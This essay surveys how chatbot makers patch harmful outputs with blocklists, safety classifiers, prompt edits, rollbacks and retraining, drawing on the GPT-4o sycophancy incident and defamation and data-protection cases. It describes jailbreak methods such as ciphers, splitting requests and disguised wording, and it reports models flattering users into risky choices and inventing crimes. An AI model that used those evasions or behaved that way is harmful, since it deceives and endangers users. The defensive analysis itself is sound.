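# Blocklists, classifier rules and system-prompt edits as responses to harmful outputs from deployed language models

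## Where a fix can be made in a deployed chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a large language model and the software its maker has built around it. The model writes text a fragment at a time, and what it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The software controls what text goes into the model and what happens to the text that comes out.

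When a deployed chatbot gives a harmful answer, its maker can change the model, the software around it, or both. A patch changes only the software and leaves the model's weights as they were. The maker might add a word to a blocklist, tighten a safety classifier (a smaller model that screens text) or edit the instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation. A training change alters the weights through new data, new rewards or further training. The maker can also roll back to an earlier version of the model or the software.

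Security researchers tend to treat a failure as a failure of the whole system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, safety policies, memory stores, monitoring and human operators as parts of a "large language model system". Faults can arise in any of these parts, and fixes can be made in any of them.

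### One request, from keyboard to screen

In an invented example, a user types "Who is Owen Tarrick?" and the chatbot answers that a court convicted Tarrick, a bookkeeper in Leeds, of fraud in 2019. No such trial took place. The text passes through several stages between the question and the answer, though products order them differently and some leave stages out.

The software first places a system prompt before the user's question. (OpenAI calls one kind of system prompt a developer prompt.) Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* says the one in the Claude apps supplies current facts, such as the names of Anthropic's products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. The model receives these instructions as text, like the user's question. Training has made it likely to follow them, but no mechanism guarantees that it will. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore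 class prompts as statistical controls, which improve behaviour without ruling anything out.

An input classifier may screen the question next. Microsoft's Azure cloud service runs both the user's prompt and the model's completion through a set of separate classification models. A flagged request can be redirected instead of refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the software sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill.

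The model then writes its answer, which usually streams to the screen a few words at a time, and checks can run while it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the software pauses the stream while a separate check examines the text, then blocks the answer or lets the stream resume. OpenAI reserves this monitoring for higher-risk uses. All conversations go through a two-step check for biological, chemical and cyber risks. A fast classifier picks out text on those topics, and a slower model, the "safety reasoner", sorts the flagged text by type of threat and blocks high-risk responses.

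The crudest fix is a string filter, which compares the text with a list of exact words or names and stops the response on a match. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced ChatGPT's refusal to discuss a handful of named people to a filter of this kind between the model's output and the user. Microsoft offers this kind of filter to its Azure customers. Each list can hold up to 10,000 terms, each an exact string or a pattern, and customers can apply it to prompts or completions. A match in a prompt returns an error, while a match in a completion cuts the text off at that point.

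### What each fix changes, and how fast

A blocklist entry takes effect faster than any other fix with a published time. On Azure, a new term takes about five minutes. The person adding it needs to know which characters to block, but not why the model produced them.

Traditional classifiers are slow to patch. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text, label them under a written policy, and train the classifier on the labelled examples. The classifier is not trained on the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

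Two fixes to Fable 5 show roughly how long it can take to train a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, after learning of a way around its safeguards. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier against the technique and the government had lifted the controls. Those eighteen days are an upper bound on the technical work, since they also include a joint review of the evidence with the government. For the biology classifier, Anthropic took "several weeks" to rewrite the rules, produce new training data from them and retrain. Both fixes still count as patches because they changed the weights of a classifier, not those of the chatbot's main model.

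OpenAI has an alternative classifier that takes the written policy as input along with the text to judge, so policy edits take effect without retraining. The company says this is faster but gives no figure. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

A system prompt edit needs only a sentence and someone with the authority to publish it. When an update made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI edited the prompt late on the same Sunday that it recognised the problem. It began a full rollback on the Monday, which took around 24 hours (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). A rollback requires a sound earlier version and discards any improvements in the newer one.

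Training changes go through a longer process. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and users' approval, among other things, and the weight given to each affects the result. The candidate model then goes through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI does not say how long a single correction takes. It shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch, many of which combined separate adjustments. This indicates how often training changes can ship, but not how long each takes to make.

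| Fix | What it alters | Published times | How to undo it | How widely it reaches | Do developers using the API get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String blocklist | A list of words or patterns | About 5 minutes for a new term at Microsoft | Delete the entry | Every text containing the string | Depends on the product: ChatGPT's name filter did not apply, while Azure customers set their own lists |
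| Classifier rule | The classifier's training or its written policy | At most 18 days for one fix and "several weeks" for another at Anthropic | Restore the previous classifier or policy | Every text that resembles the target closely enough | Yes for Fable 5, which returned to the developer platform as well as the apps |
| System prompt edit | The text in front of each conversation | The same day at OpenAI | Delete the line | Potentially every answer given under that prompt | Not for the Claude apps' prompt, as Anthropic states |
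| Rollback | The version in service | Around 24 hours at OpenAI | Redeploy the newer version | Everything that differs between the two versions | Only where the API runs the version that the maker withdraws |
| Training change | The model's weights | None for a single fix | Roll back or train again | Potentially every answer | Yes, once the API offers the new version and developers use it |

A fix can be partly a patch and partly a training change. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusing cyber requests, which the company can enable for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Enabling it does not change the model's weights, but the option exists only because of earlier training.

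An API, or application programming interface, lets an outside developer's program send requests to the model without going through the maker's app, so a fix made only in the app doesn't apply. Ars Technica found that the names that halted ChatGPT caused no trouble in OpenAI's API. Coverage can also differ between one company's APIs. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that go beyond the user's instructions on its Responses API, but not on its Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. A harmful output can therefore disappear from the public chatbot but persist in products that other companies have built on the same model.

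### One false claim and five fixes

The fixes differ most clearly in how they handle three sentences. The first is the false claim that a court convicted Owen Tarrick of fraud. The second paraphrases that claim without his name: "The Leeds bookkeeper served time for cooking his employer's accounts." The third is a true statement about a different person with the same name: "Detective Owen Tarrick of Cork gave evidence at a fraud trial."

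The effect of a string block depends on the string chosen. If the maker blocks the full false sentence, the detective's sentence still gets through, but so will almost any variation of the false one, and the model rarely words an answer identically twice. If the maker blocks the name, the filter stops most wordings of the false claim but also the detective's sentence. The paraphrase passes either way. Ordinary variation in the model's wording is enough to get past the filter, and deliberate evasion is easier still. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list changes of script, formatting and word boundaries among the ways around a filter, and conclude that matching words alone is fragile.

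A patch produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request or output, such as the detective's sentence, and a false negative when it misses a harmful one, such as the paraphrase.

A classifier rule could target the meaning, for instance "statements that Owen Tarrick of Leeds has a criminal conviction". It would probably catch the claim, and it might catch the paraphrase too if the classifier receives the user's question, which contains the name, along with the answer. The detective is a hard case because his sentence combines the same name with the same crime, so a cautious threshold would block it. Makers often choose caution. Anthropic, for example, deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on some requests that are likely benign so that they miss fewer harmful ones.

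Suppose the maker instead adds a line to the system prompt: "Do not state that Owen Tarrick, the Leeds bookkeeper, has a criminal record." The model can apply this instruction to wordings that nobody listed, so both the claim and the paraphrase become less likely, and a capable model should still discuss the detective as before. But these outcomes are not guaranteed. The model may still make the claim in some conversations, or it may decline to discuss anyone called Tarrick. The line also adds the accusation to the model's context in every conversation, including the great majority that have nothing to do with the bookkeeper.

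A rollback helps only if the latest update introduced the fault. In that case the claim and the paraphrase both disappear, and the chatbot handles the detective's sentence as it did before the update. If earlier versions made the same false accusation, a rollback does nothing for Tarrick and removes the improvements made since then for everyone else. False claims about individuals may well predate the latest update. Ars Technica attributes them to a general tendency to make things up when the model lacks information about a person, and the previous version probably had the same tendency.

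Changing the model's training has the broadest effect of any fix, and the least certain. The maker could train the model on correct answers about Tarrick, which might remove the claim but leave some paraphrases of it. Or it could reward the model for admitting ignorance about obscure people, which would help Tarrick and many others who are on no blocklist. If the maker overdid this, the model would claim ignorance about the detective too. Like a patch, a training change can correct too little or too much, but its errors are harder to locate because no single line or list entry causes them.

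### Repair, stopgap or avoidance

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether a patch is a sound repair, a stopgap until the real repair, or a way to avoid making one.

A change made outside the model can count as a repair if the thing being repaired is the whole system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that the response to an incident may change prompts, safety policies, filters, data sources or model versions, and that only some incidents call for retraining. They prefer to enforce safety properties outside the model where possible, because such controls do not depend on the model behaving well. However, their examples are mostly permissions and format checks, which are much more robust than a list of names. They also hold that no single defence is sufficient.

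Makers sometimes describe a patch as temporary. In 2025 xAI changed Grok's system prompt to stop the model from looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a developer comment in that prompt, "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* likewise announced work on training techniques and system prompts, in addition to rolling back the model update.

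The harshest view of output filtering comes from copyright law. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that filtering only suppresses the visible symptoms of unlawful training, because the protected material remains in the weights and others can recover it. The argument applies only partly to Tarrick. In their account, the wrong is complete once the copying has happened, whereas a false accusation hurts Tarrick when somebody reads it. They also reject "unlearning", which alters the weights after training, so their argument does not favour training changes over patches.

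The distinction between an output that the model no longer produces and one that software suppresses does carry over. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on Astra without the surrounding safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour separately. Tarrick might accept suppression if every route to the model ran through the same filter, but ChatGPT's filter for blocked names did not cover the API.

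## The case for patching first

There are two arguments for patching first. The first is that a patch works as a quick, temporary fix. A developer can apply it within hours, remove it just as quickly and limit it to the fault, which allows time for a proper repair. The second is that training alone may never make a model safe enough to run without filters. In that case the filters should be permanent, because several imperfect defences together work better than one.

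The emergency-care argument justifies a patch only if the developer goes on to fix the underlying problem. Under the layering argument, the filter is part of the finished product, so the developer doesn't have to remove it.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy incident

OpenAI used a patch as an emergency measure for GPT-4o in April 2025. The company began releasing an update to the model on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model agreeing with them excessively. *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (Live Science, 2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for coming off their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

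The fault came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The checks before launch did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it, as might be expected when a model's fault is pleasing people too much. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and decided to launch. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

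OpenAI says it recognized the problem on Sunday, April 27. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), first published the day before, reports that chief executive Sam Altman had already conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery. Late on Sunday night the company edited the system prompt. The developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the old and new wording, using copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted. The old prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The rollback began on Monday and reached free users overnight, and Altman expected paying users to have the earlier version later on Tuesday.

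The harm came from a training update that had gone through a slow process with many tests. The first remedy was a prompt edit, which was available the same night. This is a large part of the appeal of patching first. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even one more day of exposure mattered.

OpenAI did not need a correct diagnosis to act. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, first blamed the original system prompt for the model's flattery and announced that the company had "found an antidote". Willison reports that OpenAI later confirmed that the prompt's "vibe" line was not the cause and that the edit, an instruction against flattery, was a temporary workaround. Such an instruction can reduce flattery even when the original prompt did not cause it.

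OpenAI made the edit to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but its effect is unknown because OpenAI published no comparison of the model with and without the new wording, and a rollback superseded the edit within two days. The incident is good evidence that a prompt edit can be fast, but only weak evidence that it works. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that prompting could not simply reverse a tendency trained into the weights. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, said that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to development and training.

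Someone who favors patching first can accept both points, since the patch only has to work until the underlying problem is fixed. That may take a long time, though. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in the same article that a developer who tries to train a model not to flatter might instead train it to avoid flattery only when someone would notice.

OpenAI promised to use the time mostly to change how it approves updates. It would treat behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the trial numbers looked good. It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, offer some users an opt-in "alpha" test, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to change the model's training by giving long-term user satisfaction more weight in its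 feedback, and to build more guardrails, which are further patches.

### Updating a filter from one example

A classifier usually has to learn a new rule from examples, and the developer has very few in the first hours of an incident. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples a classifier needs.

The researchers tested six known jailbreak techniques, which are ways of writing prompts to get past a model's safeguards, such as putting the request in a cipher or leading the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns. They used these techniques against three language models, each with a small classifier screening its input. For the defence, they supplied between one and a few successful attacks of each kind. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per technique by applying the same trick to different harmful requests, a step the researchers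 call "jailbreak proliferation".

They compared five ways of using the imitations:

- retraining the input classifier on them
- writing regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, to match them
- training a simple statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the input classifier the five most similar attacks as examples
- adding a protective suffix to each user's prompt

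Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each technique, attacks succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Against altered versions of the techniques, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, the reduction was 93.6%. Regular expressions, the closest of the five to a string blocklist, also cut the original attacks' success more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the classifier did. Without the imitations, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full thousand.

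The result for harmless users is less convincing. Refusals of harmless questions rose under every method, though only slightly for the retrained classifier. The test questions came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that its curators had filtered for inappropriate content, so few were probably close to the line between harmless and harmful. The classifier's training data also included harmless questions from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped it.

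Anthropic later ran a harder version of the test while preparing safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks by hired and invited testers, split them by date, and trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of graduate-level biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected more examples of harmless advanced biology to correct this.

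The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to produce and one or two hours to evaluate, but getting it into production could add days. Anthropic estimated that most classifier adjustments of this kind would take one to ten days, while responding to attacks that required a new type of defence would take weeks to months. Its two later fixes to Fable 5's classifiers took more than ten days, so the training run seems to be a small part of the delay.

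Later work has tried to remove more of the human labour. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects prompts unlike anything in its training data and updates itself on them, and it blocked all the test jailbreaks after a median of two updates. It can miss harmful content that looks ordinary. When Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested it on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the detector flagged none of it, so the guardrail did not update.

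Ming and colleagues built a system that has updated the commercial guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. The software then generates about 4,000 training samples, retrains the classifier and tests it. A typical round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process. In two months the system resolved 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

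These results are also the best evidence so far that quick patches can stay narrow. For a new category of harmful content, the software pairs each harmful sample with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it matches gambling tips with material that discourages gambling. After the gambling round, the classifier caught 98.9% of harmful requests, up from 42.6%, and its false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. The software also blocks a release if accuracy on any earlier threat drops by more than five points. After six rounds, scores on five of six general safety benchmarks were higher than at the start, and the sixth was a quarter of a point lower. However, the test cases for new threats came mostly from Sangfor's own traffic, and the system handles only single exchanges, not long conversations.

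All of these methods work only after somebody has gotten past the filter. Peng and colleagues therefore expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage, and concede that it may be inadequate when a single output can cause substantial harm. Anthropic relied on the same condition in its reasoning about weapons. It assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and expected an effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Those odds are tolerable if a weapon takes months to develop, but limiting jailbreaks to those days does little to protect someone who stops taking medication after one flattering reply.

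### Releasing a patch safely

A rushed patch can itself cause an incident. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network company Cisco tries to avoid this, and cites security vendors whose faulty updates caused large numbers of false positives and broke customers' systems.

Cisco never edits a guardrail that is already running. Each version is fixed once released, and a new one goes in beside it. For a new text-matching rule, which they call a signature, the process has three stages:

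1. Software scans every stored prompt with the new set of signatures, and staff inspect how the matches differ from those of the old set.
2. The full guardrail, including the new signature, runs on a large collection of prompts in a test environment. This is quick because the other components have not changed and the software can reuse their stored scores.
3. Customers move to the new version gradually, while the old one stays available. If something goes wrong, Cisco can switch them back at once.

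A retrained classifier takes longer to release, from days to weeks. It first runs in "shadow mode" beside the live system, so that staff can see what it would flag before it affects anyone. The extra caution makes sense because retraining can change a classifier's verdict on inputs that nobody meant to affect, whereas a signature matches the same text every time. Swanda and colleagues therefore use signatures as interim cover while the classifier is being retrained and tested. This applies the emergency argument as a routine practice, with the repair made to the classifier instead of the chatbot's own model. They publish no error rates, so their account is better evidence for the design than for its results.

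OpenAI mentions no trial run before its Sunday-night prompt edit went live. A shadow run is also less informative for a prompt edit than for a filter. With a filter, staff can count what the new version blocks and the old one doesn't. A prompt edit changes the answers themselves, so someone has to read or grade both the old and new answers, and OpenAI had just found that its own grading missed sycophancy.

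### Filters as a permanent layer

The case for layering safeguards would hold even if retraining were quick. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* compares this approach to the ones used in aerospace and nuclear power. The company uses several safeguards because no single one is likely to be the solution, and all of them would have to fail for an accident to happen. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends independent, overlapping defences, but says they are unlikely to be enough by themselves.

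Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, the risk that all of them fail at once is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the risk is still one in ten, the same as with only one of them. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails alongside them.

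Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". For a filter around a model, the useful number is how often the filter misses an attack that has already beaten the model:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model has failed)

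Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the company's first generation of these classifiers in place. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough estimate of the classifiers' miss rate, about 5%. This estimate doesn't assume that the model and the classifiers fail independently, because the figures already include any overlap between their failures. It does depend on which attacks were tested, and attackers adapt. Further testing found two types of attack that the classifiers handled badly. Some split a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments, and others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

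The next generation evaluates each answer together with the question and adds a check on the model's internal activations that takes little compute. Anthropic found that this check and the external classifier each catch things the other misses, as Dung and Mai's argument requires. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

Permanent filters also have to add little to computing costs and rarely refuse harmless queries. The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that this limited their use in practice. The newer system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses roughly one harmless query in 2,000.

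The layering argument does not cover every kind of patch. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) counts a model as one layer, regardless of its safety training and prompt, because instructions (which it calls "Pretty Please" prompts) only work if the model follows them. Experiments in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that this is slightly too harsh. Attackers tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions, and each leak was scored for severity, up to 1. Every defence that relied on the model's cooperation allowed a leak scoring 0.9 or more when used alone. Combined, these defences held the worst leak in 5,000 attacks to 0.10.

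Output filtering was far more reliable in those experiments, but a secret planted by the operator is easy to catch because the operator knows exactly which characters to look for. Harms such as false accusations and bad medical advice, by contrast, have no fixed wording. A prompt edit, then, can work as an emergency measure but makes a poor permanent layer. A classifier can serve both purposes, as can a blocklist when the harm consists of a particular string.

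### What the case has to show

Both arguments depend on patches continuing to work. The experiments show that a retrained classifier can stop variations on a previously observed attack, but Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how the response works may design new attacks to evade it. The GPT-4o incident provides no measurement of whether prompt edits keep working.

Patches also have to stay narrow in deployment. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes classifiers that are deliberately limited to extended help with weapons and are not meant to block commonly available single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The company still expected them to catch some legitimate queries.

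Finally, the emergency argument requires someone to remove the patch once the repair is in place, and the evidence that this happens is the weakest. OpenAI called its prompt edit temporary but did not say in either post whether it removed the new wording after the rollback. Cisco uses signatures as interim protection, but Swanda and colleagues describe no step for retiring one when the retrained classifier has made it redundant. Sangfor trains each new classifier on the data retained from every earlier round, so old fixes stay in by design. The layering argument allows patches to stay, and a maker whose repair is late can switch from one argument to the other without deciding that the patch should be permanent.

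## The case that a block is not a repair

Critics of blocking mostly accept that it is fast, but they object that it leaves the fault in the model. A model that has made a false claim about someone can still produce it after the block, so the claim can reappear whenever a user reaches the model by a route the filter doesn't cover. Even where the filter works, it suppresses the claim without giving the person a correction.

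### Suppression and removal

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that "machine unlearning", the attempt to make a trained model forget something, covers two goals. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the model's weights, while suppression means keeping particular content out of the outputs. A name filter only suppresses content, because it doesn't change the weights.

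The sure way to remove data is to delete it from the training set and train a new model from scratch, which is often too expensive. Cheaper methods either need preparation before the original training run or give weaker guarantees. In practice, then, developers mostly suppress outputs, a term Bogen and colleagues use both for filters and for further training that makes an output less likely without ruling it out. If the maker of the chatbot in the earlier example trained it to stop accusing Owen Tarrick, the accusation would become rarer, but nobody could guarantee that it was gone.

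When an accusation is false, the developer may also have nothing to delete. If no document in the training data says that a court convicted Tarrick, the model put the claim together from what it had learned about bookkeepers, fraud and courts. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model may still generate after the developer has deleted every trace of it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's holiday photographs. A model retrained without any mention of Tarrick could accuse him again, perhaps more readily, since it would have less information about him.

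This weakens the critics' demand that makers remove false claims instead of suppressing them. Critics can still argue, more modestly, that a block changes what one product displays, and that the product's maker shouldn't describe a blocked claim as corrected.

Utsunomiya and colleagues take the argument further in copyright law. They assume, for the sake of argument, that after-the-fact measures work perfectly, so that the treated model's outputs are statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the disputed material. Even then, they argue, the developer remains liable for the copying, just as a thief who returns the goods may get a lighter punishment but has still committed theft. They also worry that if a company caught using material unlawfully only has to delete the files, it keeps the capability it gained from them and has a commercial incentive to do it again. They propose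 that developers save the model's state often during training, so that they can return to a point before a disputed source was used and continue training without it.

Their conclusion depends on the premise that training on protected work without permission infringes copyright, and they acknowledge that the law is unsettled. The conclusion also doesn't apply to defamation, where the harm comes only when somebody reads the claim. It might apply to European data protection law, which covers information a company holds as well as information it publishes.

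### Silence about a person

ChatGPT once made up a sexual harassment claim against the law professor Jonathan Turley. It said the claim arose from a trip to Alaska with students in 2018, while he was teaching at Georgetown, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. There was no such trip, and Turley has never taught at Georgetown. Later, ChatGPT began returning an error whenever his name came up. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that OpenAI responded by "erasing the individuals in question" without fixing the mistake itself. He says the company never contacted him.

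An error message doesn't correct the earlier false story, so people who read it before the block have no reason to change their minds. People who ask afterwards may wonder what the professor did to cause the block. A filter inside ChatGPT also has no effect on other products that run on OpenAI's models. When the Washington Post looked into the story, it found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, had repeated the claim.

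Turley asks whether people should have a "positive right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten. He concedes that American law has no established precedent for one. He expects any solution to come from legislation, because executives have little reason to undo such blocks if they face no liability. A general right to appear in a chatbot's answers would be hard to defend, since nobody has a right to appear in an encyclopedia. His complaint is stronger if it is limited to people about whom the chatbot has already said something false. OpenAI's product had spread a false story about him, and the block did not correct it.

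Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, also rejects the blocks, for nearly the opposite reason. In Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, he says that hard-coding names may be the cheapest way for AI companies to avoid nuisance legal threats, but isn't sustainable or scalable. He doesn't explain why, but the list grows with every person who complains loudly enough, doesn't help people who don't know they have been defamed, and blocks true answers along with false ones.

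Masnick also discusses Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had written about using EU law to delete the data ChatGPT had on him. OpenAI appears to have responded by blocking his name. If so, the company had to keep his name on a blocklist, even though he wanted his data deleted. Bogen and colleagues point out that this is a general problem with filters, because an operator may need to retain the information it is trying to hide.

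Turley wants companies to answer for their mistakes, but Masnick would hold them responsible for less. He regards a language model as a tool whose users need to know that it can be wrong. He thinks anyone who publishes or otherwise uses its output without checking it should bear the liability. On this view, OpenAI did not owe Turley a block or a repair.

Masnick's rule works reasonably well when a user posts a chatbot's accusation online as fact, but badly when an employer asks about Tarrick, believes the answer and hires someone else. The rule covers the employer in principle, but Tarrick will probably never learn what happened, and the next employer may get the same answer. Only the maker can stop all of these answers at once, which is a good reason to give it at least some of the duty.

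### Accuracy under EU data law

The legal dispute in Europe is about whether suppression is enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. It also gives individuals the right to have errors about them corrected and to see what data a company holds on them.

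In April 2024 the Vienna privacy non-profit noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian regulator about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date on prompts containing his name only by blocking everything about him.

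The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years. The story had his home town and the number and sex of his children right, so anyone who knew him could have taken it to be about him. Holmen contacted OpenAI and got what noyb describes as a template answer.

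noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) contains the legal argument against blocking. A company cannot simply hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally, because the GDPR applies to internal data as much as to shared data. noyb concedes that hiding the information may limit the damage. Like Utsunomiya and colleagues, it locates the wrong partly inside the system, where an output filter makes no difference.

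Showing that the system contains false data about Holmen is difficult. A language model has no entry for Holmen that is either right or wrong, as a customer database would, and the murder story may not have existed anywhere until the model generated it. noyb says only that the incorrect data "may" remain, and adds that nobody can be certain it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

Yet noyb doesn't ask for that. Its *Complaint* (2025) to the Norwegian regulator mainly asks for an order requiring OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning is further training, which Bogen and colleagues class as suppression. noyb also asks for a temporary limit on the processing of Holmen's data while the regulator investigates, and a block on his name would be an obvious way to comply. So even noyb seems willing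 to accept something like a block as an interim measure, though it objects to OpenAI stopping there.

Neither complaint has produced a ruling. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the first case, records that the Austrian regulator tried conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not for Austria alone to handle. By January 2025, a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI's European business, had the case. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its AI cases, still listed it as pending two years and five months after filing. In the Holmen case, noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model. Ireland took the lead anyway, and noyb listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing it.

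Enforcement elsewhere in Europe offers little guidance. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European regulator had by then published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The same article reports that regulators have changed products through pressure alone, for example by getting OpenAI to let people opt out of training. Pressure may also settle the accuracy question, but that would leave no precedent on whether a block is sufficient.

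### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

American plaintiffs have brought the issue to court as defamation. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot, Meta AI. In the complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), he alleges that he first learned of the problem in August 2024, when a user posted a screenshot on X in which Meta AI placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee. His lawyer wrote to Meta the same day the screenshot was posted. Four days later, an email from a Facebook support address suggested contacting "the party responsible for posting the content", although the content came from Meta's own chatbot.

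Starbuck alleges that Meta AI kept repeating the claims for months, until Meta "fixed" the problem by removing his name from its written answers. In April 2025 he learned that a voice feature in Instagram and Facebook was still making false claims about him, including new ones. It allegedly said that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct on January 6, that he had promoted Holocaust denial, and that the authorities should consider taking away his parental rights.

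If this account is right, it is a clear example of what the critics predicted, because Meta blocked the claims in written answers and they came back in spoken ones. Starbuck also says that Meta's training data had retained the original lies, but the evidence for that is weak. Elsewhere in the complaint he says that Meta AI invented the accusations, and new details such as the guilty plea look more like fresh inventions than stored falsehoods. But a model that keeps inventing accusations is no easier to contain with a filter than one that has memorised them.

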